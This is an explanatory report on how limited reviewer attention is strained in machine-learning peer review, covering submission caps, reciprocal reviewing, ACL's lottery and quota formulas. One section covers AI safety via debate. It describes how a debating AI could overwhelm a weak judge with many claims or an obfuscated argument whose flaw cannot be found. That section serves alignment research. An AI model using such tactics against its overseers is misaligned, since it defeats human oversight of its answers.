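# Limits, duties and costs on arguers: can submission caps, reciprocal reviewing and fees protect a judge's attention, in peer review and in AI debate?

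## Why can cheap arguments exhaust a judge?

Journals, courts, funding agencies and planning offices all rely on judges, people who read other people's arguments and decide which ones hold up. Their time is limited. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention runs short where information is plentiful. He thought a new information system helps a busy organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

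The shortage matters more because arguments usually take far less time to make than to check, so judges run out of time before arguers do. Anyone can say in five seconds that the waving flag proves the moon landing was faked, but a proper answer (a rod held the flag out, and there was no air to stop it swinging) takes a minute or two. The programmer Alberto Brandolini joked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. He didn't measure that figure, but the asymmetry is familiar, and some debaters use it as a tactic. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the tactic the "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, a creationist speaker who packed more claims into his time on stage than any opponent could answer.

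### How papers became cheap

Scientific peer review long avoided this problem. A typical paper took months to write and a few hours to review, so the work of writing papers unintentionally limited how much reviewers had to read.

AI writing tools have removed much of that protection. In September 2026 the programme chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning venues, wrote that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who do not know the related work and cannot verify the paper's main claims. Some are easy to recognise. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists twenty submissions to ICLR 2027 with provisional or missing material, many with captions saying that the numbers are placeholders for real measurements. In one, the abstract has a blank where the principal findings should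 be. Shah found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand, and he warns that the captions do not establish that AI was involved. At the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), an editor-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten papers that were headed for rejection without review, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. Those papers were picked because they looked bad, so they cannot show how common this is, but they do show that someone can now submit a paper without having understood it.

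Copying takes even less effort. ICLR (2025) reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper, some perhaps paraphrased by a language model, without acknowledging the others. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, uses the term "thinly sliced contributions" for the related habit of submitting many papers with small variations on one theme. Each copy takes a reviewer as long to read as an original, even though the author can paraphrase a paper with almost no effort.

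It is harder to say how much of the recent growth in submissions comes from AI. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal, *Organization Science*, have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, while the writing has got worse. The study covered nearly 7,000 abstracts submitted between January 2021 and February 2026, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026). But in machine learning, the growth began before the AI tools arrived. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, found that the number of papers per author had more than doubled over a decade, to over 4.5 a year, and most of that decade predated the tools. At ICLR's 2026 conference, a detection company judged 61% of papers mostly or wholly human-written and only 9% more than half AI-written, according to Plagiarism Today's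 *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The 9% probably understates AI's role, because a detector of AI prose will miss a paper if an AI ran the experiments but a person wrote the text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) compared early 2026 with 2025 and found submissions up 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. That could be because people are sending weak papers to journals they expect to be less selective, but it could also be legitimate growth.

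### The count at ICLR

ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders can measure its judges' workload. The most widely seen figure for the 2027 conference, 60,000, is better understood as a number of entries in the submission system, though Hiemstra (2026), for one, shared it on social media as a number of papers. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, a report by 侯 (2026) for the newspaper China Science Daily, explains that submission numbers on OpenReview, the website ICLR uses, passed 60,000 once authors had registered their abstracts. ICLR's call for papers set the abstract deadline for 18 September 2026 and the full-paper deadline for a week later, and an author can register an abstract without finishing the paper.

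Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) provide a firmer series in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, counting only papers that had received reviews. Submission totals are also available for the two earlier years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) takes the 2025 total from the conference's fact sheet, and ICLR (2026) published the 2026 total.

| Conference year | Submissions | Papers with reviews |
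|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11,603 | 11,423 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 18,791 |
| 2027 | over 60,000 entries at the abstract stage | 40,458 by early November |

Abstracts that never became papers, rejections before review and early withdrawals could all have contributed to the gap of about 20,000 in the last row. On the like-for-like count in the right-hand column, the load grew by about 65% in one year and 115% in the next. Arbuzov and colleagues say that AI tools are a common explanation for the second jump, but that their data don't test it.

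The supply of reviewers did not keep up even before that jump. ICLR listed 18,325 reviewers for 2025, and 18,054 people wrote the reviews for 2026, when there were two thirds more papers. The first figure counts people listed and the second counts people who delivered reviews, but the difference would have to be very large to change the conclusion. For 2027, reviewers had posted 125,048 reviews by early November. At three hours each, the working figure used by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), that comes to 188 years of full-time work for the first round of one conference. Much of this work goes to papers that never appear on the programme. They put the share at three quarters for NeurIPS, a sister conference that received 30,709 submissions in 2026.

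Ratings of the same ICLR paper varied about as much in 2025 as in 2023, although reviewers who run short of time might be expected to grow careless and disagree more. The strain appeared instead in the number of reviews and the rating scale. By early November 2026, papers under review for ICLR 2027 had 3.09 reviews each on average, compared with 3.8 to 4.1 in the previous four years, and reviewers scored them on a scale of four levels, down from six.

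Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how this affects decisions. They count a paper as good if it ranks in the top 32% by reviewers' shared judgment, whether or not that judgment is right. In the simulation, 63.9% of the papers accepted under 2026 conditions were good, compared with 58.5% under 2027 conditions. Most of that loss came from the thinner reviewing and the coarser scale, and less than a percentage point came from noisier ratings. These figures come from a model, and the researchers inferred that the new arrangements are a response to overload. Still, it is a believable account of exhaustion, in which every paper gets a little less attention and good papers near the cutoff are more likely to be rejected.

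Criticism has become easy to produce as well. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet on the first 2027 reviews, relays a complaint from Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin that a language model can easily find a hundred limitations in any paper, even the best ever written, but seems unable to tell which of them matter. Someone else in that discussion proposed asking whether the paper's main conclusion would change if the authors fixed the fault. Answering that question takes judgment, so the work falls to the area chair, who must weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. An area chair who receives three long lists of true but minor objections is in much the same position as Gish's opponents.

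### Four kinds of rule

Venues have responded in several ways. A submission cap limits how many papers or proposals one person may submit to a venue in a given period; ICLR set its cap at twenty for 2027. Reciprocal reviewing requires submitters to review others' work, so that more submissions also bring more reviewers. Desk rejection lets an editor or chair reject a paper before full review. A submission fee is a payment the venue keeps whatever the outcome, while a deposit, or bond, is money or another stake that the arguer loses only if the argument fails.

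### Debate between AI systems

The same shortage of attention arises in a proposal for supervising AI. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate the answers, but the ratings are of little use when the questions are too hard for the raters. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to address this in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns arguing opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner without seeing an answer key. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training strengthens whatever behaviour won.

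The idea behind debate is that a judge who cannot answer a question can still referee an argument about it by checking only the point on which the debaters finally disagree. Suppose one debater claims that a bridge design is safe, citing a calculation of a thousand steps. It splits the calculation into ten sub-claims of a hundred steps each. Its opponent picks the sub-claim it disputes, and the first debater splits that one into ten smaller pieces. After one more round, a single step is left, perhaps whether someone copied a steel strength correctly from a table. The judge has read thirty short statements and checked one. If the calculation contains an error, a capable opponent can steer the debate towards it. If there is no error, the opponent will end up disputing something the judge can see is true. A debater who lies should therefore lose, so training should discourage lying.

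In an idealised mathematical model, a judge with limited time who hears one advocate can settle the problems that computer scientists call NP, those where a correct "yes" has a short, checkable proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. PSPACE contains NP, and most experts believe it is far larger. Real debaters are not perfect, so the theorem is a reason to try debate but does not guarantee that it works.

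Irving and his co-authors based their hope for debate on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Brandolini joked that the opposite is true, but they can both be right because they had different refuters in mind. Brandolini was thinking of a person who must find the counter-evidence alone. In a debate, a rival AI system as skilled and patient as the liar looks for it, and the judge only has to examine what the rival finds. This works only if the rival finds counter-evidence and the judge has time to examine it.

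### Too many arguments, or one that nobody can fault

The condition about time fails when there are more arguments than the judge has time to read. Suppose a planning officer has one afternoon to decide on a garage, and a neighbour sends in three hundred objections. Each is weak and easy to judge, and the applicant can answer it in a line. But reading an objection and its answer takes two minutes, so reading them all takes ten hours. The officer will not finish, and may conclude from the number of objections that some of them must have merit. Shah's placeholder papers also take up time without being hard to judge, since any reviewer who reaches the caption can see what is wrong.

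The condition that a debater can find the flaw fails with an obfuscated argument, one that people know or suspect is wrong although neither debater can locate the faulty step. Suppose a builder's four-hundred-line estimate for a new kitchen comes to half of what every neighbour paid for the same job. The owner and a rival builder are both sure the total is too low, but every line looks reasonable, and the error could be in one line or spread in small amounts across fifty. The rival can't show where the estimate is wrong. In a debate, the judge would then see a detailed case from one side and only a denial from the other.

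The two can look alike in practice, because both leave a judge with more material than they can check. They differ in whether the opponent, given plenty of time, could point to the flaw. ICLR's chairs note that verifying whether a paper is correct can take a huge amount of work, but a mistake that takes a specialist a week to find can still be found.

The two problems need different remedies. Limiting the neighbour to five objections would spare the planning officer most of the reading. Limiting the estimate to ten lines would not help the kitchen owner, because the builder would merge the four hundred items into ten subtotals and make the error even harder to find. A method for tracing hidden errors in estimates, if one existed, would still leave the planning officer with three hundred letters to read.

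## Do caps on each author's submissions reduce the load?

Caps reduce the load very little at the largest machine learning conferences, because hardly any author reaches them. A limit of 20 papers per person would have removed about 1% of the submissions to ICLR 2025, and the number of papers ICLR has to review has more than tripled since then. Lower limits remove more papers, including some by junior researchers who did not exceed the limit themselves but wrote with a very prolific co-author.

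### Current limits

Machine learning conferences set their caps per meeting, while journals and funders usually set theirs per year. AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, limited each author to ten submissions for its 2026 meeting and kept that limit for 2027, though it no longer counts papers in two special tracks. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allows 25. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project (Shah, 2026, *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*).

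| Venue | Limit per person | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 and 2027 | 10 papers | Not stated in the submission instructions |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Chairs reject papers at random |
| CVPR 2025 | 25 papers | Chairs reject the latest submissions |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers | Chairs reject the excess, in no stated order |
| NIH | 6 applications a year | NIH does not accept them |
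| JPART | 3 papers a year, or 2 if editors desk-reject both | The author waits until January |

While abstracts are still coming in, ICLR flags authors who are over the limit. A professor with 23 papers can then withdraw three or take their name off three. Author lists can't change after the abstract deadline, so the professor can then only withdraw papers. If the total is still too high when full papers are due, the chairs desk-reject papers at random until everyone complies.

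The cap in the last row of the table, from the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, depends partly on quality. JPART (2026) received 119 submissions in April 2026, compared with 45 to 50 a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023, and they attribute the problem largely to generative AI. Since 1 July 2026 an author may submit three manuscripts in a calendar year, but after two desk rejections the author can't submit again that year. Rejections after peer review don't count towards those two, so a careless paper uses up more of an author's allowance than a serious one that reviewers turn down.

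That design suits a journal because papers arrive all year, so the editors can usually decide on one paper before the author submits the next. ICLR receives all its submissions at a single deadline, so it could not do the same within one conference. JPART is allowing everyone one extra submission and one extra desk rejection in 2026, and it will review the pilot in June 2027.

### Few authors reach the limit

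When ICLR defended its new limit of 20 papers per author, it reported that fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than that to its 2026 conference. None of them had more than 20 accepted, and many had acceptance rates well below the conference average. The chairs wrote that they find it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, and that they could have defended a much smaller limit. They didn't set one because junior researchers in large groups don't always control which papers the head of the group expects to join, and a tight limit at short notice could have left them unable to submit their work.

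Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, applied hypothetical caps to 11 years of public ICLR submission data, all from before the conference had a real cap. In the 2025 data, a cap of 20 papers per author would have removed 126 of 11,672 submissions (1.1%), and a cap of 10 would have removed 889 (7.6%).

Those percentages allow a rough guess about 2027. If prolific authors wrote the same share of papers as in 2025, the cap of 20 kept out about 440 papers, while the number under review grew by more than 21,000. A cap of 10 would have kept out roughly 2,700 more, about an eighth of the growth. The effect could be smaller, because a professor can take their name off a paper and their co-authors can still submit it. It could also be larger, if AI tools would otherwise have pushed many more authors past 20 papers.

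More fundamentally, a cap on each author still lets total submissions grow with the number of authors. At a conference with 50,000 authors and five names on every paper, a cap of 20 papers per author would still permit 200,000 submissions (50,000 × 20 ÷ 5), and twice as many authors could submit twice as many papers. Well before submissions approach that number, the load grows because new authors arrive and people who used to submit one paper now submit two, and a cap of 20 affects neither group.

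A venue can cap the total instead. When the journal TMLR opened in 2022, it had over 150 action editors (the editors who oversee individual papers) and over 1,500 reviewers, with strict quotas on how many papers each would handle. TMLR calculated that they could manage 150 submissions a month and announced that it would temporarily stop taking submissions if that capacity ran out. Such a cap keeps the load within what reviewers can handle, but it turns away good and bad papers alike, depending on when they arrive. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) recorded that submissions reached about 150 a month in 2024, up from about 100, but by then the journal had 418 action editors and 2,026 reviewers. In June 2026, with submissions growing rapidly, TMLR announced annual quotas for each author.

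A cap that almost nobody reaches can still be useful, because it limits the damage one person can do. ICLR's figure of 0.2% reflects what people did in 2026, but someone with an AI system that writes papers could submit hundreds if no rule stopped them. The chairs gave "excessive spamming" as one of their main reasons for the limit.

A cap low enough to restrict authors could also improve the quality of submissions, because authors would have to choose which papers to send. JPART's editors hope that authors who can submit less often will value each submission more and check it more carefully. Shah cites some evidence from an experiment at ICML in 2023 that authors can rank their own papers well, although co-authors don't always agree about which of their joint papers is best. But each of these limits covers a single venue, so an author who holds back a weak paper from one conference can send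 it to another, where reviewers will have to read it.

### What removal does to junior co-authors

Suppose a conference caps submissions at one per author, and a professor submits two papers, each written with a different student. The chairs have to reject one, so a student who kept to the rule loses their only submission.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, proved that chairs cannot always avoid this. They call a removal ideal if it leaves every author who was over the cap exactly at the cap and every other author with all their papers. An ideal removal always exists when there are one or two authors. With three or more, there are cases where none exists, including the professor with two students. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are, but in machine learning it is not unusual for a senior researcher to have students with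 one paper each.

If some unfairness is unavoidable, chairs can at least try to keep it small. Cao and colleagues measure an author's cost as the share of their papers that the chairs reject. A professor who loses one paper out of 26 has a cost of 1/26, while a student who loses their only paper has a cost of 1. The researchers then define two measures for the conference as a whole, and lower is better on both. Worst-case fairness is the highest cost that any author bears, and average fairness is the mean cost across all authors. (Those names come from the version that Cao and colleagues published at ICML. The preprint called them individual and group fairness.)

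In their main example, a professor has 26 papers under a cap of 25, and a student is a co-author only on the last one. The professor must lose one paper under any method of removal, but the method determines whether the student loses their only paper.

| Paper the chairs reject | Worst-case cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One that the student did not work on | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| One chosen at random | 0.08 (expected) | 0.04 (expected) |
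| The last one submitted | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Rejection by order of submission, which CVPR used in 2025, is clearly the worst method in this case. It also gives a prolific researcher's co-authors a reason to race each other to submit first, which has nothing to do with the quality of their work. Under ICLR's random rejection, the student has a 1 in 26 chance of losing the paper. That is much better, but chairs could have avoided the risk altogether by looking at the author lists.

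Finding the removals that minimise the worst loss to any one author is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Minimising the average loss is easier, because linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can handle a conference with tens of thousands of papers. The average measure tends to protect students, since removing a student's only paper adds far more to the total loss than removing one of a professor's 26. But it guarantees nothing to any particular person, and the average can be low even when one student loses everything.

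Cao and colleagues used constructed examples because conferences don't publish their desk-rejection data. A later study of ICLR by Li and colleagues, which shares three authors with that work, used real submissions to estimate how many rejections are avoidable. When two authors are both over the limit, chairs can save papers by rejecting one that the two wrote together, because that brings both totals down. With the best possible choice of papers, a cap of 20 on the 2025 data would have led to 111 rejections instead of 126, and a cap of 10 to 773 instead of 889. The "up to 19%" reduction in the study's title comes from a case where rejections fell from 26 to 21. At a cap of 20, careful selection would have saved 15 papers out of more than 11,000, which matters a good deal to the people who wrote them, but most of the rejections come from the cap itself. Minimising rejections also doesn't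 necessarily protect students, since a paper by two prolific professors may well have a student on it.

### Charging less for shared papers

The student's trouble arises because a fixed cap counts a paper in full against every co-author's allowance. Each member of a team of twenty uses up as much of their allowance as someone who wrote a paper alone. Dividing the count, so that each of five authors uses a fifth of a paper, would correct this, but it would also let an author with an allowance of two papers submit ten by adding four friends' names to each.

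Shah derived a charge that lies between the two. The derivation needs some measure of what an author gives up by adding names, and Shah takes it from earlier research on how people assign credit for joint work. In that model, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors receives 1/*H(a)* of the credit, where *H(a)* is the harmonic number:

*H(a)* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*

For five authors this comes to 137/60, or about 2.28. The lead author gets about 44% of the credit, the second author half as much as the lead, the third author a third as much, and so on. The model has support from surveys of how researchers in several fields perceive authorship.

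Now let *k* be an author's budget for the year and *f(a)* the charge to each author of a paper with *a* authors, with *f*(1) = 1 for a paper written alone. An author who always works alone can submit *k* papers and earn *k* units of credit. If the same author puts *a* names on every paper and stays in the lead position, they can submit *k*/*f(a)* papers and earn 1/*H(a)* from each. Padding gains them nothing as long as the new total is no larger than the old one:

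*k* / (*f(a)* × *H(a)*) ≤ *k*, which means *f(a)* ≥ 1/*H(a)*

Any charge above that threshold deters padding, but a lower charge is less of a burden on people who really do work in teams. Shah therefore uses the lowest charge that satisfies the condition, which is 1/*H(a)*.

One more term completes the rule. Shah argues that every listed author adds something to the congestion and gets some benefit from the paper, however long the list is, so part of the charge should not shrink. The organisers choose two numbers: *N*₁, the most papers a person may submit if they always work alone, and *N*∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed with any number of co-authors. Each author starts with a budget of *N*₁, and every paper costs each of its authors

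*f(a)* = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞) × 1/*H(a)*

In Shah's example the budget is 2 and the ceiling is 20. The fixed part of the charge is 2/20 = 0.1, and the rest is 0.9 divided by the harmonic number *H(a)*. A solo paper uses 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 of its author's budget. With five authors, each is charged 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49, so someone who always works in teams of five can submit four papers a year, while a solo author can submit two. Beyond five authors the charge falls very slowly, because harmonic numbers grow very slowly. An author would need about 4,500 names on every paper to submit ten a year.

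Shah proves that under this rule a lead author can never earn more credit by padding than by working alone. Authors further down the list can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit by padding, and only because nobody can submit a fraction of a paper. Trading names doesn't help either. If two solo authors each add the other to a paper, each paper counts as 0.7 against each author's limit, and their combined total rises from 2 to 2.8.

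These proofs are about credit, but reviewers' load depends on the number of papers. An author who adds four idle colleagues to every paper can submit four papers instead of two, which doubles the reading, even though the author's own credit drops from 2 to about 1.75. The rule prevents this only if authors value credit as the model assumes. A job applicant who expects the hiring committee to count papers would still have a reason to add idle coauthors.

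### The quota TMLR chose

TMLR, where Shah is an editor-in-chief, adopted a more generous version of the rule. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow two papers a year for someone who always works alone and nine for someone whose papers always have nine authors.

Those numbers fall outside the range where padding is guaranteed to give no advantage. Under Shah's generalised rule, organisers choose a team size and set how many papers a member of such a team may submit. The guarantee holds only if that number, divided by the solo limit, is no larger than the harmonic number for the team size. For nine authors the harmonic number is about 2.83, so with a solo limit of two, the limit could be at most five papers, whereas TMLR allows nine.

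The generalised rule makes room for the extra papers by replacing each term 1/*j* in the harmonic sum with 1/*j*^*p* and lowering *p* until the numbers fit. At *p* = 1 the charge is the harmonic one, and at *p* = 0 each author is charged 1/*a*. TMLR's numbers give a *p* of about 0.54. The charge also loses its fixed part, so there is no longer a ceiling that holds for every number of co-authors.

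The next table shows what this means for an author who could submit two papers alone, for a total credit of 2, but is considering putting nine names on each.

| Rule | Papers allowed with nine names on each | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Harmonic quota, ceiling of 20 | 4 | 1.41 |
| TMLR's quota | 9 | 3.18 |
| Charge divided equally | 18 | 6.36 |

Under TMLR's quota, the padded author gets 59% more credit than the honest one, and reviewers receive nine papers instead of two. Shah's paper describes this trade-off and presents the choice of numbers as a way for organisers to settle it. TMLR's choice may well be sensible, since the harmonic quota in the example would limit a member of a genuine nine-person team to four papers a year, and many good groups write more than that.

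TMLR has other defences against padding. A paper can be submitted only if every listed author has enough quota left, so a colleague who lends their name gives up part of their own. Papers that the editors desk-reject still count against the quota. The journal requires each author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and people who open duplicate accounts risk penalties as severe as a lifetime ban. Reviewers and action editors get double the quota, four papers alone or eighteen in teams of nine, which rewards them for their work but leaves the incentive to pad unchanged. The defences work less well when more researchers have colleagues with quota to spare, and a colleague who never planned to submit to TMLR loses nothing by lending their name.

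### Papers cut into thin slices

These quotas limit only the number of papers, so an author with enough allowance left can split one result into three papers or submit three versions of it. This is tempting because reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck. If a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance and reviewers judge three disguised copies independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 66%. AAAI's *Main Technical Track* call for papers refers to such copies as "multiple lottery tickets" and lists them among its punishable ethics violations.

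ICML's 2026 rules target this slicing directly. Everything an author submits to the conference counts as prior work for that author's other submissions. If two of the papers are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must include anonymous copies of the related papers in the supplementary material. A reviewer who receives one slice can then see the others and judge what this one adds. AAAI has a similar policy for 2027. Its organisers may assess overlapping papers by the same authors together, and may reject a paper if too little of it would be new once another is published.

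Rules like these deal with the part of the problem that caps miss, but they also use up attention. A reviewer who checks for slicing has to look at two or three related papers instead of one. Authors who disguise their copies are unlikely to cite them, so somebody has to find the copies among tens of thousands of submissions.

ICML relies on heavy penalties to make up for the low chance of getting caught. The chairs may desk-reject every paper by any author of an offending submission, and they warn that this includes all the papers of a group leader who knew nothing about it. The threat gives group leaders a strong reason to read the papers submitted under their names. It also repeats, on a larger scale, the unfairness that Cao and colleagues found in caps. A student whose only paper has the same group leader as an offending one could have it rejected without having sliced any work into extra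 papers or come near a limit.

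## Does making authors review restore the balance?

Making authors review keeps the load steady only if nearly every paper comes with somebody who can review. At the largest machine learning and language processing conferences, many papers now lack such a person. Where the condition holds, as at a radio observatory that has used the method since 2021, the reviews get written and the rankings look much like an expert panel's.

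Caps try to hold down the number of papers, while reciprocal reviewing tries to make the number of reviewers grow with it. Suppose every paper needs three reviews and has one author who writes three. A conference with 1,000 papers then has 1,000 people to write 3,000 reviews, and a conference with 40,000 papers has 40,000 people to write 120,000. Each reviewer writes three either way. In general:

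*reviews per reviewer = papers × reviews per paper ÷ reviewers*

The load rises whenever papers grow faster than reviewers, even if every qualified author does their duty.

### Papers that arrive without a reviewer

This happened in 2026 at ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which reviews papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. ARR already required authors to review, and for its January round it had told all of them to register for reviewing duty and threatened to desk-reject the papers of those who didn't. ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the numbers for the January and May rounds. The loads in the table assume that each paper gets three reviews, the minimum ARR promises, and that everyone does an equal share.

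| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 |

In January there were about eight reviewers for every ten papers. In May there were 6,569 more papers but only 2,003 more reviewers, or about three for every ten extra papers. The load on area chairs grew even more, because their number hardly changed.

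ARR could calculate the shortage only after the deadline, once it had checked which authors were qualified to review. It then relaxed the qualifications it required of reviewers and assigned more reviews to authors with several papers, some of whom had asked for a light load. ARR apologised for the late notice and acknowledged that the change might make the reviews worse. It could not reduce anyone's share, because nobody was available to take over the work, but it let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

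According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. These roughly 6,500 papers needed at least 19,500 reviews, and their authors supplied hardly any. Without those papers, the same 10,636 reviewers would have had about three reviews each to write.

### ACL's lottery

The new policy, which ARR first applied to papers due on 12 October 2026, limits reviewing to the capacity available. It works as follows:

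1. The authors of each paper name a "service contributor", a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. This is usually one of the authors, but an outsider can do it.
2. The contributor confirms that the paper is "ready for consideration for acceptance at a top-tier conference". An outsider must know the paper well enough to vouch for it.
3. One person can support at most two papers. In return they may have to write up to ten reviews, or sixteen recommendations if they serve as an area chair.
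4. If too many papers name the same person, ARR picks at random which ones keep that support.
5. The remaining papers go into a lottery, along with those that named nobody or whose contributor did not register within 48 hours of the deadline. ARR reviews as many as it has room for and desk-rejects the rest.

ACL Rolling Review also makes contributors responsible for finding a qualified substitute in an emergency. If they don't, ARR desk-rejects the papers they support and any others they co-wrote. Contributors have to finish their reviews even if ARR has desk-rejected the paper they were supporting. Resubmitted papers need a contributor too, since they take as long to review as new ones.

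How many papers win the lottery depends on how many reviews ARR asks its contributors to write. At the proportions seen in May, 62 of every 100 papers have a contributor and 38 don't. Each paper needs three reviews, so the supported papers use 186 and the unsupported ones need 114. If contributors write five reviews for each paper they support, which is the maximum, they produce 310. That leaves 124, enough for all 38 unsupported papers. At four reviews per supported paper, only 62 are left over, and about 20 of the 38 get in. At three, no reviews are left over, so none of the 38 get in.

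Unlike TMLR's cap on total submissions, ACL's cap protects authors who supply a reviewer and puts all the risk on those who can't. It also enforces the balance that the older duty only encouraged, because ARR no longer accepts papers for review before finding people to read them.

### One paper for groups with nobody qualified

Other conferences have been gentler with such groups. For 2026, ICML asked authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and required anyone with four or more papers to serve in some role. Reviewers could expect about five or six papers each and could not ask for fewer. ICML also offered free registration to the top 25% of reviewers.

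For 2027, ICLR and CVPR let an author submit at most one paper that has no author qualified to review. Both conferences judge qualification by past publications. CVPR counts only publications listed in an author's OpenReview profile, so the limit could wrongly apply to a researcher whose profile is incomplete.

| Venue | Who is qualified | If no author is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Main author of two peer-reviewed papers in related venues, with research experience equal to a second-year graduate student's | Nominations in good faith carry no penalty |
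| ICLR 2027 | Author of one accepted paper at any of 24 venues | One paper per author |
| CVPR 2027 | Author of one accepted paper at a listed venue | One paper per author |
| ARR, October 2026 | Based on publications, with a manual check for people with a strong reviewing record | An outsider supports the paper, or it enters the lottery |

ICLR published data from its 2026 conference to support its limit. About 20% of submissions had no author on the programme committee. Chairs desk-rejected a quarter of them, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The chairs added that many of the papers without a committee author were excellent.

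Papers without a reviewer were weaker on average, but the limit removes few of them. Only about 40% of them, or 8% of all submissions, had an author with more than one such paper, and each of those authors can still submit one. If they typically had two each, the limit would have removed about 4% of all submissions. ICLR expected much higher numbers for 2027, so the limit may have kept out more than 4% that year. ARR refused to give newcomers a free paper because most people with unsupported papers had submitted only one, so one free paper each would have let nearly all of those papers back in.

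### Who ends up doing the work

*Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) applies the ICLR 2027 reviewing duty to the conference's 2026 submissions. Under the rule, a paper with a qualified author must have one who is registered for at least three reviews, and an author with three or more papers must register for six. If everyone had done the minimum, authors would have supplied 63,879 of the 75,859 reviews the conference received, or 84%. The true shortfall would depend on how authors changed their behaviour, since nobody in the 2026 data was responding to the rule.

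Xing and Brian found that 8.7% of papers had no author with a qualifying publication. ICLR's figure of 20% is the share of papers with no author on that year's committee. The gap suggests that roughly one paper in nine had an author who could have reviewed but didn't. A duty to review can recruit those people, but it can't help with the 8.7% of papers that have no qualified author.

The duty also falls unevenly. An average 2026 paper had 5.68 authors and received 3.83 reviews, so each author's share of the work was about 0.67 reviews per paper. Someone who registers for a single paper must write three reviews, about 4.5 times their share. Someone with 20 papers has a share of 13.5 reviews but must write only six, less than half. The required number matches an author's share at about nine papers.

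However, very prolific authors were too few to cause most of the shortfall. Together, authors with three or more papers would have written about 24,000 reviews more than their share. The shortfall came from the large majority of authors, who did not have to review because they were unqualified or a co-author had registered instead.

The rule doesn't deter authors from submitting more papers once they have submitted three. The third paper requires an author to do three more reviews, but the fourth to the twentieth add none. Xing and Brian predict that some authors will stop at two papers to avoid the extra duty, while those who go past two will submit as many as they can. They suggest requiring qualified authors to do about 0.87 reviews for each paper they submit, which would have covered the whole 2026 load.

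### Gift authorship

Groups with nobody qualified to review can get round the limit at ICLR and CVPR by adding a qualified co-author who did none of the work. At ICLR, this raises the number of papers they can submit from one to twenty.

The harmonic quota from the previous section does not stop lead authors from adding gift authors. Under its credit model, two papers with a gift author give the lead author 1.33 units of credit and twenty give 13.3, compared with 1 for the single paper they could otherwise submit. Xing and Brian calculate that at ICLR's limits, a gift author would have to take more than 95% of the lead author's credit before the lead author stopped benefiting. A stricter definition of "qualified" would increase the number of teams that gain from adding a qualified author. If only ICLR papers counted, that number would rise from about 5,600 to about 12,000.

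ICLR's chairs admit that their rule encourages gift authorship. They say they are watching for it, and they set the limit of 20 papers partly to stop anyone from lending their name on a very large scale. ICLR also publishes authors' names at the end of the process, even on rejected papers, so a gift author risks some embarrassment. But a researcher who already owes six reviews can put their name on another paper without any extra work.

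Xing and Brian would remove the incentive by letting every team submit up to the general cap. Adding a qualified co-author would then create a duty to review but would not let the team submit more papers. This would work, but ICLR would no longer limit the group of papers with the lowest acceptance rate.

ACL's policy offers a better option, since an outsider can support a paper without becoming an author. Doing so uses one of the outsider's two places and can require them to write up to five more reviews, and ACL can penalise people who keep vouching for bad papers. Someone could still sell their support, but only twice per round.

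### Reviewers who would rather not

Having enough reviews doesn't help a conference if the reviews are careless. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper, calls compulsory reviewing for all eligible authors a "slow-acting poison" because the policy assumes that everyone who can publish a paper is also able and willing to review others well. The paper recommends sensible opt-outs, while keeping authors responsible for their share of the work.

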